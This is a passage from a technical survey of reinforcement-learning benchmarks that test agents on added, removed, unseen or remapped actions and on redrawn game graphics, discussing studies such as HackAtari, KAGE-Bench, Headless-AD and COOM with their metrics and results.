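The final return depends on both how well the agent adapts and how much it forgets. In the removal sequence, the agent trains last on the smallest action set, and the tester then restores the missing actions and includes those results in the average. An agent could learn to play perfectly with three actions and still get a low score because it has forgotten how to play with seven.

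This seems to be what happened to fine-tuning in MiniGrid. During the last stage of training, its return fell by 0.60 with seven actions and by 0.56 with five. Without those two losses, its final return would have been about

0.52 + (0.60 + 0.56) / 3 = 0.91

The same correction raises AACL only from 0.80 to 0.85. So AACL's lead of 0.28 comes from remembering the larger action sets, and there is no sign that fine-tuning did worse at learning to play with three actions. The other sequences fit this explanation, since fine-tuning did badly only when the sequence ended with the smallest set. When the action set grew to seven and then shrank to five, fine-tuning scored 0.87 and AACL 0.91. When it shrank to three and then grew to seven, they scored 0.88 and 0.90.

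The forward-transfer results are better evidence that AACL adapts. After training only on the seven-action set, AACL's return with three actions was 0.91 higher than before any training. The fine-tuning agent, which at that point was an ordinary agent trained on seven actions, gained 0.42. Neither agent had trained with three actions, so this is a zero-shot test of removing actions.

When actions are added, forward transfer is a poor measure of whether an agent learns to use them. After training with three actions, AACL gained 0.89 on the seven-action task and the ordinary agent gained 0.59. But an agent can score well by using only the three actions it knows, so a high value mainly shows that the new ones didn't disrupt its play. MiniGrid is also a weak test of whether agents learn to use new actions, because the first three are enough to cross an empty room and the others save only a few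 steps. BigFish is a better test because a fish that can only move up and down has far fewer ways to reach its food.

AACL has the highest forward transfer in only three of the six tests in the table above. CLEAR is ahead in MiniGrid with added actions (0.58 to 0.57) and in Atlantis with removed actions (0.57 to 0.53), and fine-tuning is ahead in BigFish with removed actions (0.23 to 0.19). Pan and colleagues nevertheless write that AACL has the highest forward transfer in MiniGrid, and they stress this as a benefit of its action representation. AACL's advantage lies more in its overall return than in consistently better transfer. The differences in transfer are small, and CLEAR's final return in that Atlantis test was only 2,903, so these results don't make CLEAR the better method.

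Without the penalty on changing the decoder, the method scored 0.86 in MiniGrid with added actions, the same as fine-tuning, and 0.73 with removed actions, well above fine-tuning's 0.52. The action representation therefore seems to account for most of the benefit when actions are removed, but without the penalty it does little for the final return when actions are added.

AACL's returns also reached only 40% of the supposed upper limit in BigFish with removed actions and 11% in Atlantis. Without a separate reference agent for each action set, it's hard to tell how much of this gap is due to poor adaptation.

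In their benchmark's formal definition, Pan and colleagues assume that the best policy uses each shared action with the same probability before and after a change. When actions are only added, the old actions' probabilities already sum to one, so the best policy would never use a new action. This conflicts with the purpose of testing added actions. The experiments don't depend on the assumption, though, and in BigFish the agents' returns rose as their action sets grew.

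The choice of games also limits the results. Pan and colleagues left out Breakout and Backgammon because removing actions can make those games impossible to complete. They left out Demon Attack and Galaxian because adding the ability to fire while moving may have no visible effect. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave only one game from Procgen and one from Atari. In both, the new actions are variations on the old ones, such as moving diagonally or firing from another cannon. Neither game tests whether an agent would give up a successful strategy when a single new action makes a better one possible, as the platform agent must do to reach the coins on the ledges.

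## Actions the agent has never used

In the addition tests, the agent trained with each new action before the tester measured how well the agent used it. A harder test introduces the new actions only at evaluation, when the agent's weights no longer change. For example, a robot might get unfamiliar tools, or a recommender system might receive new products.

Without outside information, an agent can pass this test only by luck. Suppose a tester adds two buttons to the platform game, one for a double jump and one that ends the episode, and numbers them 4 and 5 at random. Nothing in the agent's training distinguishes them, so its first press of a new button is wrong half the time. If only one of 50 new buttons is useful, the first press finds it 2% of the time, however good the training was. The result therefore depends on what the tester tells or shows the agent about the new buttons, so a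 benchmark has to specify this in advance.

### Learning about actions from recordings

Jain and colleagues set out this problem in 2020 and built four environments to test it. In each one, they used about half the actions for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test. In every test episode, the agent gets a random selection of the test actions.

| Environment | Task | Actions | Information about each action | Available per episode |
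|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid World | Get past a wall of lava | 1,024 sequences of five moves | 1,024 paths through an empty grid | 50 |
| Recommender | Get clicks from simulated users | 10,000 products | A ready-made list of 16 numbers | 500 |
| CREATE | Steer a ball to a goal | 2,111 tools, such as ramps and cannons | 1,024 paths of a test ball | 50 |
| Shape Stacking | Build a tall, stable tower | 810 shapes | 1,024 images | 20 |

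The method has two stages. In CREATE, a script first launches a test ball at each tool from many angles and at many speeds, and records the ball's path. An encoder network compresses each tool's recordings into a list of 128 numbers, called the action representation. Training adjusts the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the recordings from this list. The encoder trains only on the training tools, but it can process recordings of any tool.

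The second stage trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. For each available action aᵢ, a network takes the state s and the action's representation cᵢ and outputs a score f(cᵢ, s). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ exp f(cⱼ, s)

The sum runs over all actions in the available set A. The same network scores every action, so a new action needs no new weights. In the earlier platform example, left, right and jump had scores of 1, 2 and 5, and an untrained output gave double jump a score of 0 and a probability of 0.6%. If this kind of network gave double jump a score of 6 based on its recordings, the probability would be 72% on the first attempt.

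A policy can still overfit to the training actions by relying on a few of them. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues gave the policy a different random selection of training actions in each episode. They also rewarded it for varying its choices and kept the version that did best on the validation actions. Without the random selections, the policy scored higher on the training actions and lower on unseen ones.

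The full method beat the alternatives on unseen actions in all six main tests, three of which were CREATE tasks. One alternative was a standard network with a fixed set of outputs. At test time, the researchers replaced each action it chose with the most similar new one. This network did well on the training actions but poorly on new ones, because two actions can behave alike overall but differ in a way that matters for the task. For example, two ramps at slightly different angles have similar recordings, but perhaps only one sends the ball to the goal.

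Jain and colleagues also measured how much retraining the method saves. In a CREATE task called Push, agents trained from scratch on a new set of tools took about 3 million steps to match the method's zero-shot performance. A standard agent with a new output layer needed more than 1 million. But the flexible policy had already trained for 60 million steps, so it saves steps overall compared with starting from scratch only after about 20 new sets of tools. Recording a set of 50 tools also takes 51,200 launches of the test ball, although testers can reuse the recordings for other tasks.

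Performance also depends on how unfamiliar the actions are. In the main CREATE test, the unseen tools belonged to the same classes as the training tools and differed mostly in angle, by at least 15 degrees. In a stricter test, the agent trained with tools such as trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans and conveyor belts. It still succeeded fairly often, but the generalization gap was larger. In Shape Stacking, the same kind of split led to poor results. Performance fell gradually as the researchers made the test tools less like the training tools, so a tester can look for an adaptation frontier by varying this similarity.

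### Actions that depend on each other

The 2020 policy scores each action regardless of which others are available. In *Know Your Action Set*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2022) point out that this fails when actions depend on each other, as when a nail is a good choice for hanging a picture only if there is also a hammer.

The AGILE method adds a network that adjusts each action's representation based on the other available actions before the policy scores it. Training determines which actions influence which. The action set changes only between episodes, so the agent can plan around a missing action.

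One test uses a grid with two rivers of lava, one orange and one pink. The agent always has five basic actions and gets two of four extra skills, including "dig orange lava" and "dig pink lava". Stepping into lava kills the agent unless it uses the matching skill on the next step, so it has to know that it has the skill before it steps in. Agents that didn't receive the list of available actions, including a standard agent with masking, always took the long way round. All the agents reached the goal every time, so the difference showed only in the return, which was higher for shorter routes.

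In a modified version of CREATE, many tools work only when they touch an activator, such as fire for a cannon or electricity for a fan. Here AGILE did 30–50% better than simpler versions that gave the policy only an overall summary of the available tools. The summary was enough in the grid, where there are few relations to learn.

These dependencies are a problem for tests that remove or add one action at a time. Suppose a picture hung with nail and hammer is worth 10 points, one hung with hook and tape is worth 8, and nothing else works. Removing the hammer lowers the best possible score by 2 points and removing the tape doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 10. Single removals would make the agent's position look much safer than it is. Single additions can make new actions look less useful than they are. If an agent has none of these tools, adding only the hammer or only the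 nail gains nothing. Its uptake would be 0 divided by 0 in both tests, although adding the two together would make 10 points available.

A tester should therefore add or remove actions that work together as a group, or draw whole action sets at random. Random sets require many reference agents. Training one agent on many sets and telling it which set it has would take less computation, but that agent may perform worse than is possible with a given set. Taboga and colleagues found a similar gap when they varied buildings instead of actions. In 100 simulated houses, policies trained for one house each did substantially better than a single policy trained on many houses, even when the single policy received a description of the house.

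### Finding out by trying

An agent can also learn what an action does by using it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Headless-AD, an agent that does this with fixed weights. It extends Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of another algorithm's learning. Each record runs from the first poor attempts to competent play, and the transformer learns to predict the next action. In a new task, it improves as its own record of attempts grows.

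The original method has one output per action. When Sinii and colleagues shuffled the action labels, its success rate fell, and training it on shuffled labels didn't help. Headless-AD doesn't have a separate output for each action. At every training step, each action gets a new random vector (a list of numbers), so the network can't memorize what a vector stands for and has to infer the action's effect from what happened when the agent used it. The network outputs a vector, and the agent picks either the action with the closest vector or a random action, with closer matches more likely. The input begins with the vectors of all the available actions, so the network can choose actions the agent hasn't tried yet.

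The simplest tests were bandits, tasks in which each action, or "arm", gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. Headless-AD trained on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and was then tested on bandits with up to 50. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches Thompson sampling, the standard algorithm that produced the training records. The last two columns show the scores when the researchers left out the opening list and when they used ordinary random vectors instead of vectors at right angles to each other.

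| Arms | Headless-AD | Without the opening list | With ordinary random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

These results are strong for larger action sets, but a bandit's arms differ only in how often they give a reward. Darkroom, a grid where the agent has to find a hidden goal, is a better test of unfamiliar actions. Each action is a sequence of three steps, which gives 125 actions. Headless-AD trained on 50 of them. Its success rate averaged 87% across several action sets, including one with only the 75 unseen actions and one with all 125. On these larger sets, it beat versions of the original method trained on them from scratch.

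The unseen actions were often not very new, though. Three steps can take the agent to only 25 positions relative to its start, so many of the 125 sequences end in the same place. To address this, Sinii and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained on actions that moved the agent 0, 1 or 3 cells and tested on actions that moved it 2. Performance fell slightly but stayed far above chance.

They describe the approach as zero-shot because no weights change, but by the definitions used here it is in-context. The agent also had many attempts. The Darkroom settings allow 1,000 episodes per task, and the agent tried 57 different actions on average. Jain and colleagues' agent has to choose well in its first episode, so the two results aren't comparable. Sinii and colleagues also warn that an agent learning by trial may do something harmful before it learns to avoid it. In the platform game, an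 agent that tests an unknown button at the edge of a pit may fall in before it can try another.

### Fewer recordings

Recordings avoid this danger, but someone has to make them. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) tested how well an agent performs with only 5, 7 or 9 recordings per tool. They say earlier work used 45, but the appendix to the 2020 paper gives 1,024, so the reduction may be much greater than they suggest.

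Their method, AGLO, trains the encoder to tell the recordings of different tools apart and to use similarities between them. During policy training, it also creates artificial tools by blending the representations of two real ones. The table shows how often the ball reached the goal in three CREATE tasks when the agent had only unseen tools. The last two columns show results for Jain and colleagues' encoder and a simpler one from the same study, both with the same few recordings.

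| Task | Recordings per tool | AGLO | Jain and colleagues' encoder | Simpler encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Push | 9 | 21% | 5% | 6% |
| Navigate | 5 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Navigate | 9 | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Obstacle | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 9 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

AGLO is clearly better, but it still fails in more than three quarters of episodes. Most of its advantage comes from the artificial tools. Without them, its success rate in Push with five recordings drops from 23% to 7%. This suggests the policy's narrow experience of tools was at least as big an obstacle as the shortage of recordings. Alchihabi and colleagues don't report results with the full number of recordings, which would show how much the shortage lowers performance.

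### New controls in a building

Building2Building, a building benchmark by Taboga and colleagues, includes four tests in which the controls change between training and evaluation while the building and the reward stay the same. In one type of heating and cooling system, the agent trains with 5 controls for air flow and then gets 5 more for the temperature of the supplied air. In a larger, central system, the number of controls rises from 33 to 36. The other two tests reverse these changes, going from 10 controls to 5 and from 36 to 33. This is a good design because a tester can compare adding controls with removing them in the same building.

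Taboga and colleagues define these tests without an adaptation budget and don't report results for them. Their experiments cover changes of building instead. In one, a single policy trained on four types of building with 4 to 36 controls beat a conventional controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings. That policy receives a description of each building's rooms and equipment and has a separate output layer for each type of equipment, so it can handle more units of a familiar type. But if it had never controlled supply temperature in training, the weights for that control would presumably be untrained, and the description alone wouldn't help.

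The benchmark's standard score divides the agent's return by that of the conventional controller, which adjusts both air flow and supply temperature. Losing the temperature controls makes the agent's task harder, and the resulting drop in this score would look like a failure to adapt, so the tests with fewer controls need a separate reference agent.

### Familiar controls with hidden meanings

An action can also become unfamiliar if its effect changes while its label stays the same. Attri's 2026 preprint, *ActionShift*, tests this with a simulated robot arm that picks up, pushes, pulls or stacks cubes. The policy outputs a list of numbers, one for each control channel. The benchmark keeps the cubes and physics the same but changes what the channels do, and it gives the policy no description of the change. It can swap channels, reverse their direction, change their scale, delay them or invert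 the gripper. It can also treat a number as a target position instead of a movement.

Policies that succeeded in 98–100% of episodes with the normal controls succeeded in only 0–0.7% with the hidden ones. A policy trained by imitation did just as badly. Attri then left the policies unchanged and added an adapter, a program that uses the arm's responses to infer what the channels do and translates the policy's outputs. Some adapters first make up to six small test movements. The table gives success rates for picking up a cube.

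| What the adapter knows in advance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% |
| What a network learned from practice with other control schemes | 0% |
| The kinds of change that can occur | 45.8% |
| A list of nine possible control schemes | 98.7% |
| The actual control scheme | 100% |

The list matters far more than the test movements. With the list but no test movements, the adapter still succeeded 92.9% of the time, because the arm's ordinary movements were usually enough to identify the right scheme. Learned adapters without the list stayed close to 0% even with test movements. The task is much harder without the list because six channels in any order, each possibly reversed, already allow 6! × 2⁶ = 46,080 combinations. A tester who gives an agent a short list of possibilities should count it as part of the adaptation budget, like a set of recordings.

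These failures are compatible with Headless-AD's success with shuffled actions, because Headless-AD had hundreds of attempts at simple tasks, while the learned adapters had a few test movements or a single episode with a robot arm. Attri left out in-context transformers because no faithful reproduction of an existing one was available, so it is unclear how they would perform with the same amount of interaction.

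Delays were a separate problem. When the arm responded 2 to 4 steps late, the policy picked up the cube in only 2.7% of episodes, even with an adapter that had been given the control scheme. A new policy, trained with varying delays and given its last four actions as input, picked it up in 52.8%. Information about what an action does is not enough if the policy has never learned to act ahead of time. A test of hidden action meanings should therefore leave delays out or score them separately, against a reference agent trained under the same delay.

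### Starting without a list of actions

*The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents YamRL, a method that gives the agent no list of actions. The policy network generates a sequence of bytes, and a decoder turns it into a value such as a whole number, a decimal or a list. The environment either carries out the value as an action or rejects it. If the value is rejected, the agent loses 0.1 points but its situation doesn't change.

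The researchers trained the same kind of network separately on three tasks, with three seeds each. The trained networks succeeded in 36 of 60 episodes of a key-and-door puzzle that accepts whole numbers, 50 of 60 in a grid that accepts pairs of numbers, and 29 of 60 in a pole-balancing task that accepts a decimal number as a force. In the grid, the environment rejected about 99% of the values generated during training, but the agent could still learn because it could try again from the same position. A game with moving enemies wouldn't allow that.

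This design avoids the fixed output layer, since the network can in principle generate a command that didn't exist during training. But the network still has no information about what an untried command does. Hou and colleagues leave open whether a trained policy can transfer to another environment, and they didn't add commands after training. A simple first test would be to make the key-and-door puzzle accept one more number, for an action that shortens the route, and measure how many attempts the agent needs to find and use it.

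## Changing a game's appearance

A visual test changes only a game's colours, textures or drawings. If a skilled agent then scores worse, the new appearance caused the drop, provided that the redrawing did not also alter the actions, rules or layout.

### A controlled redrawing

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an agent without memory, redrawing a game has the same effect as leaving the game unchanged and replacing the agent's policy. Suppose the platform agent jumps at the edge of a pit with probability 0.85 in the forest version and 0.20 in the city version. The pit is the same, so the whole drop in return comes from the changed probabilities. The argument requires that the two versions differ only in what the agent sees. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the same condition in its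 definition of visual generalization.

A careful test could go as follows:

1. Train agents on the original game, using several seeds.
2. Redraw the game. Play the same sequences of actions in both versions and check that the rewards and the positions of all objects match.
3. Inspect the new pictures in the form in which the agent receives them.
4. Train reference agents on the redrawn game from the start.
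5. Run the tested, reference and random agents on the same levels of the redrawn game, without retraining, and report the adaptation score.

The third step matters because Atari agents usually receive small greyscale images. The usual conversion turns both a pure red of brightness 200 and a pure green of brightness 102 into the same dark grey. An agent therefore could not see an enemy in that red on a field of that green, even though the tester could see it easily.

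New drawings can also hide or reveal information. If the pits in the city version are the same colour as the road, the agent can't tell where to jump. If the city version has an arrow pointing to the ramp, the agent gets a hint that the forest version lacked. The reference agents help detect both problems, because their return on the redrawn game will be lower when information is hidden, and higher when it is revealed, than the return of agents that trained and played on the original.

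### HackAtari

Most evidence on redrawn Atari games comes from HackAtari, which can change a game by editing its memory (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024). In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' speeds. The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 200, covering over 30 games. Many of them change the rules, so a HackAtari score doesn't necessarily measure visual adaptation.

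Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the larger collection to test whether agents could cope when games became easier or only changed colour. They reasoned that failure in an easier game suggests the agent had learned a shortcut, whereas failure in a harder game may be due to the difficulty. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. This shortcut stops working in a variation where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

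They tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen image, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. All six had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The researchers then tested them without retraining on 32 variations of 17 games. Their main measure was

performance change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

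A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. Adding 1 gives an adaptation score in which the agent's old return replaces the reference return. This substitution is reasonable when only the game's appearance changes, but not when the rules change too.

The human study used 15 games with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. The results are probably based on 128, since the appendix reports that 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

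People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the other agents generally did worse. IMPALA's interquartile mean over all 32 variations was still above expert human level, so that figure doesn't reveal many of the large drops in individual games.

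### Colour changes and rule changes

The table separates changes in colour from changes in the rules. The third score column shows results for a PPO agent that received maps of the objects' positions instead of the screen image. This agent trained for only 40 million frames, so its starting scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Variation | PPO, screen image | IMPALA, screen image | PPO, object maps | People |
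|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colours** | | | | |
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 97 → 96 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 371 → 390 | 8 → 10 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 371 → 372 | – |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 | – |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,990 → 8,042 | – |
| **Rules** | | | | |
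| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 19 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent pauses | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 7,990 → 1,864 | 2,407 → 13,223 |

The effect of a colour change depends heavily on which object changes. PPO played Breakout as well with red bricks as with the original colours, but it could hardly play with a red paddle and ball. In the recoloured River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all five screen-based agents tested scored below random play, which earns about 1,476 points. An agent that had only stopped recognizing objects might do about as well as random play, so the new colours probably led these agents into systematic mistakes.

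The agent with object maps was almost unaffected by colour changes but lost much of its score under most of the rule changes. Its resistance to colour changes is largely built in, because the software that locates objects reads their positions from the game's memory. The comparison therefore shows that the screen-based agents struggled because of how they processed the image, but it doesn't show that the object-based agent had learned to recognise objects better. Colour did affect an agent that used another object-based input, which the paper calls "object masks". Its score fell from 216 to 99 when the paddle and ball turned red.

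The human results are weaker evidence about colour than they first appear. In Boxing, people averaged −2.8 on the original, below the random agent's 1.5, so they had almost no skill for a colour change to disrupt. In Breakout, they averaged 8 points, compared with 391 for PPO. The human study didn't include the recoloured River Raid. Everyone played the original games first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as the rise from 460 to 2,431 when Kangaroo's enemies were removed.

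Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that Atari games look very simple, so the results may not carry over to more realistic settings. They add that researchers could start tuning their agents to HackAtari's particular variations, and that these variations have no common scale of difficulty, so the size of a drop in performance is hard to interpret.

### River Raid with restricted firing

One of the rule changes nearly removes an action. In ordinary River Raid, the player scores by shooting enemies. In the variation, the gun works only in critical situations, such as when the jet faces a bridge, and the player can score by dodging enemies.

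People adapted very well, with scores more than five times as high as before. The random agent scored 520. On a scale from the random score (0) to the human average (1), PPO scored

(933 − 520) / (13,223 − 520) = 0.03

and IMPALA 0.09. SCoBots, an agent that uses decision trees based on the properties of objects, raised its score from 2,230 to 2,741, or 0.17 on the same scale. It was a weak player to begin with, so its improvement doesn't make it good at the variation.

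This is strong evidence that the screen-based agents couldn't switch from shooting to dodging without retraining. It is an imperfect test of removing an action, because the gun still works in places and dodging seems to have become much more rewarding, which removal alone wouldn't cause. The study also included no agents trained under the restriction, so it is unclear how well the same algorithm could have learned to dodge.

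The 2024 paper does include such agents for several other variations, which makes it possible to calculate adaptation scores. All the agents here are PPO agents trained for 10 million frames.

| Variation | Trained on original | Trained on variation | Random | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
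| Frostbite, ice blocks don't move | 265 | 991 | 59 | 0.22 |
| Pong, opponent pauses | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 | 0.20 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 0.14 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

In Frostbite, the agent's return fell only from 313 to 265, but the reference agents reached 991, so the variation had become much easier and the agent missed most of the benefit. One-armed Boxing also resembles removing an action, since the punch button remains but loses half its effect. The agent's return fell from 90.9 to 1.9, while agents that trained with one arm reached 82.2, so nearly all the drop was a failure to adapt.

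In Kangaroo, by contrast, agents scored 0 without enemies even when they had trained on that variation. Human players averaged 12,200 in the same study, so points were available, but the trained agents never learned to score them. The zeros for Kangaroo in the 2025 results are therefore poor evidence that agents failed to carry over a skill, because the same kind of agent may be unable to learn the easier game in the first place.

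### Learning a redrawn game and transferring to it

An agent trained on the original game may fail on a redrawn version, even if that version is easy to learn from scratch. The one-colour version of Freeway is a mild example. Agents that trained and played on it scored slightly higher than agents that trained and played on the original (32.7 against 31.4), but agents moved to it after training on the original scored only 24.6.

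*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured only learning, not adaptation to a changed game. The researchers built a platform game with a key, a door, ladders and enemies, and redrew it to hide the clues people normally use. A different group of 120 people played each version, so nobody had practised on another one.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
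|---|---|
| Original drawings | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading drawings, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently, space filled | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these clues hidden | 20 minutes |

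People evidently relied on knowing what keys and ladders are for. They relied even more on assuming that distinct objects are worth visiting and that similar-looking things behave similarly.

Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch on versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The agent learned the versions with hidden meanings, hidden objects and textured empty space about as quickly as the original. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suggest it slowed down because image-processing networks apply the same filters across the whole screen and so treat similar-looking things similarly. The averages include only successful runs, so a version could have made failure more common without this showing in the results.

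These results are consistent with HackAtari's. Dubey's agent started without any associations between pictures and actions, so new pictures put it at no disadvantage. The HackAtari agents had learned over 200 million frames to associate actions with one set of pictures. Showing that agents can learn the city version of the platform game establishes only that its drawings are usable. Measuring transfer requires training agents on the forest version and testing them on the city version.

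### Retraining on redrawn Doom levels

Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *COOM*, studied agents that keep training after each change. The agent trains for 200,000 steps on each Doom task in a sequence. In the "cross-domain" sequences, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies on the same map, but the walls, floors and enemies look different from task to task. The agent has the same 12 actions throughout, each a combination of moving, turning and firing.

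Some versions also change the size of the enemies or the height of the agent's viewpoint, or add obstacles that block its path, so the changes aren't purely visual. The shortest sequence is probably the closest to a test of appearance alone, because its four versions (Default, Red, Blue and Shadows) don't include the ones named for obstacles and resized enemies.

COOM places success on a scale from a random agent (0) to an agent fully trained on the task (1). Its forward transfer measures faster learning during training on a new task, so it differs from the head start before training that Pan and colleagues measure:

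forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A is the agent's average success while it trains on the task, and B is the average for an agent that starts from scratch. If B is 0.5, for example, a forward transfer of 0.32 means A is 0.66.

In the four-version sequence, ordinary fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.32, so training on earlier versions helped the agent learn later ones. But its success on earlier versions fell by an average of 0.63 by the end. A tester who checked only the newest version might therefore conclude that fine-tuning had adapted successfully. PackNet, a method that freezes the most important weights after each task, had a forward transfer of 0.40 and no forgetting. The software told every agent, including PackNet, which version it was playing, even during testing, and a tester should count this advantage in the adaptation budget.

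*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in Doom, which tested trained agents on new wall textures without further training. The new textures lowered an ordinary agent's average score by 11%. The drop was only 1% for an agent that also received correct labels for the objects on the screen, and 5% when another network predicted the labels. The experiment covered two retextured versions of one map, and the paper recommends testing more textures before drawing conclusions.

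### Changing one visual feature at a time

KAGE-Bench lets researchers test different kinds of redrawing separately. Its game is a simple platformer with left, right and jump actions, much like the invented example. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on 34 pairs of versions, with ten seeds for each pair. The versions in each pair differ in one visual feature, and an agent succeeds if it covers nearly the full distance. The table gives average success rates.

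| What changes | Original appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as shifted hues or noise | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Added characters or shapes that do nothing | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own figure | 76% | 60% |

A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds 59% of the time. Agents that faced new filters or lighting succeeded far less often, so the unfamiliar images seem to have misled them, as in River Raid. But the fixed policy's return was very poor because the game penalizes every jump, which is a good reason to report both success rate and return.

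The success rates also make the agents' movement look worse than it was. With new filters, the agents still covered 88% of their earlier distance on average, but success requires covering 490 of about 500 units, so one misjudged jump could turn a success into a failure. However, the researchers recorded each agent's best result at any point in training, which makes the results more favourable than tests of the finished agents would be.

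Some changes may hide information. Adding seven shapes identical to the agent's figure reduced success by 92%, but a person might also lose track of which figure to control. Training reference agents with the extra shapes would show how much of the drop was avoidable.

Agents trained only on a black background lost 99% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% on the same new colours. Testers should therefore report how varied the training images were, since an agent that has seen several backgrounds has had practice in ignoring them.

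Changing the agent's own figure did the least harm in Cherepanov and colleagues' tests, but recolouring the player in Boxing ruined the screen-based agents' performance. The researchers warn that their ranking applies only to one game and one family of agents, and the Boxing result supports that warning.

The training method may also affect how well a model handles new appearances. *Wan-R1* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that solves mazes by generating video. On 3D mazes with unfamiliar textures, the model produced exactly the right solution 79.2% of the time, while two versions trained only on worked examples did so 43.1% and 50.0% of the time. The model draws a solution instead of choosing actions in a game, so this is only indirect evidence about game-playing agents.

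### Cheaper reference agents

Researchers have begun to use HackAtari as a shared test. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to test agents on all 25 colour combinations of Breakout's paddle and bricks. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used its variations to test agents trained on 13 Atari games.

Its developers have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that testers can replace the drawings directly instead of searching for the right memory cells. In *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), they trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on variations without retraining. In several games, changing the drawings without changing the gameplay made screen-based agents fail. The paper recommends reporting visual changes separately from changes to rules or rewards,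 whereas the earlier averages combined them.

The rewritten games also run much faster. Training a screen-based agent for 100 million steps takes an average of 32 minutes on one GPU. Training reference agents with ten seeds on one redrawing of each of the 15 games would take 15 × 10 × 32 minutes, or 80 GPU-hours. This makes it practical for a visual test on these games to include the reference agents that the 2025 study lacked.

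## What Cobbe et al.'s generated games measure

Procgen, Cobbe et al.'s collection of generated games, varies layout and graphics together from level to level. Its scores are good evidence of how an agent copes with new levels, but poor evidence of how it would cope with unfamiliar graphics or a different action set.

### Sixteen games and fifteen actions

A program generates each Procgen level from a number. The number determines the layout, the background, the drawings of the objects, and where and when enemies appear. In Leaper, which resembles the arcade game Frogger, it also determines how many lanes of traffic and river the player has to cross. In BossFight, it sets the health of the enemy ship and the sequence of its attacks. The games are deterministic within a level, so the same actions always have the same result.

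The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Each of the 15 shared actions is a combination of buttons, and its effect depends on the game. In Ninja, the player can throw stars at several angles. The throwing buttons have no use in Maze, where the mouse can only move up, down, left or right.

According to the software's PyPI page, *Procgen Benchmark*, about 7% of levels in the game Jumper end after one step whatever the agent does, and nearly all of these give no reward. An agent that completed all the remaining levels would average about 9.3 points out of 10. The developers leave such bugs in place so that new results remain comparable with published ones.

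### Learning a game or memorizing its levels

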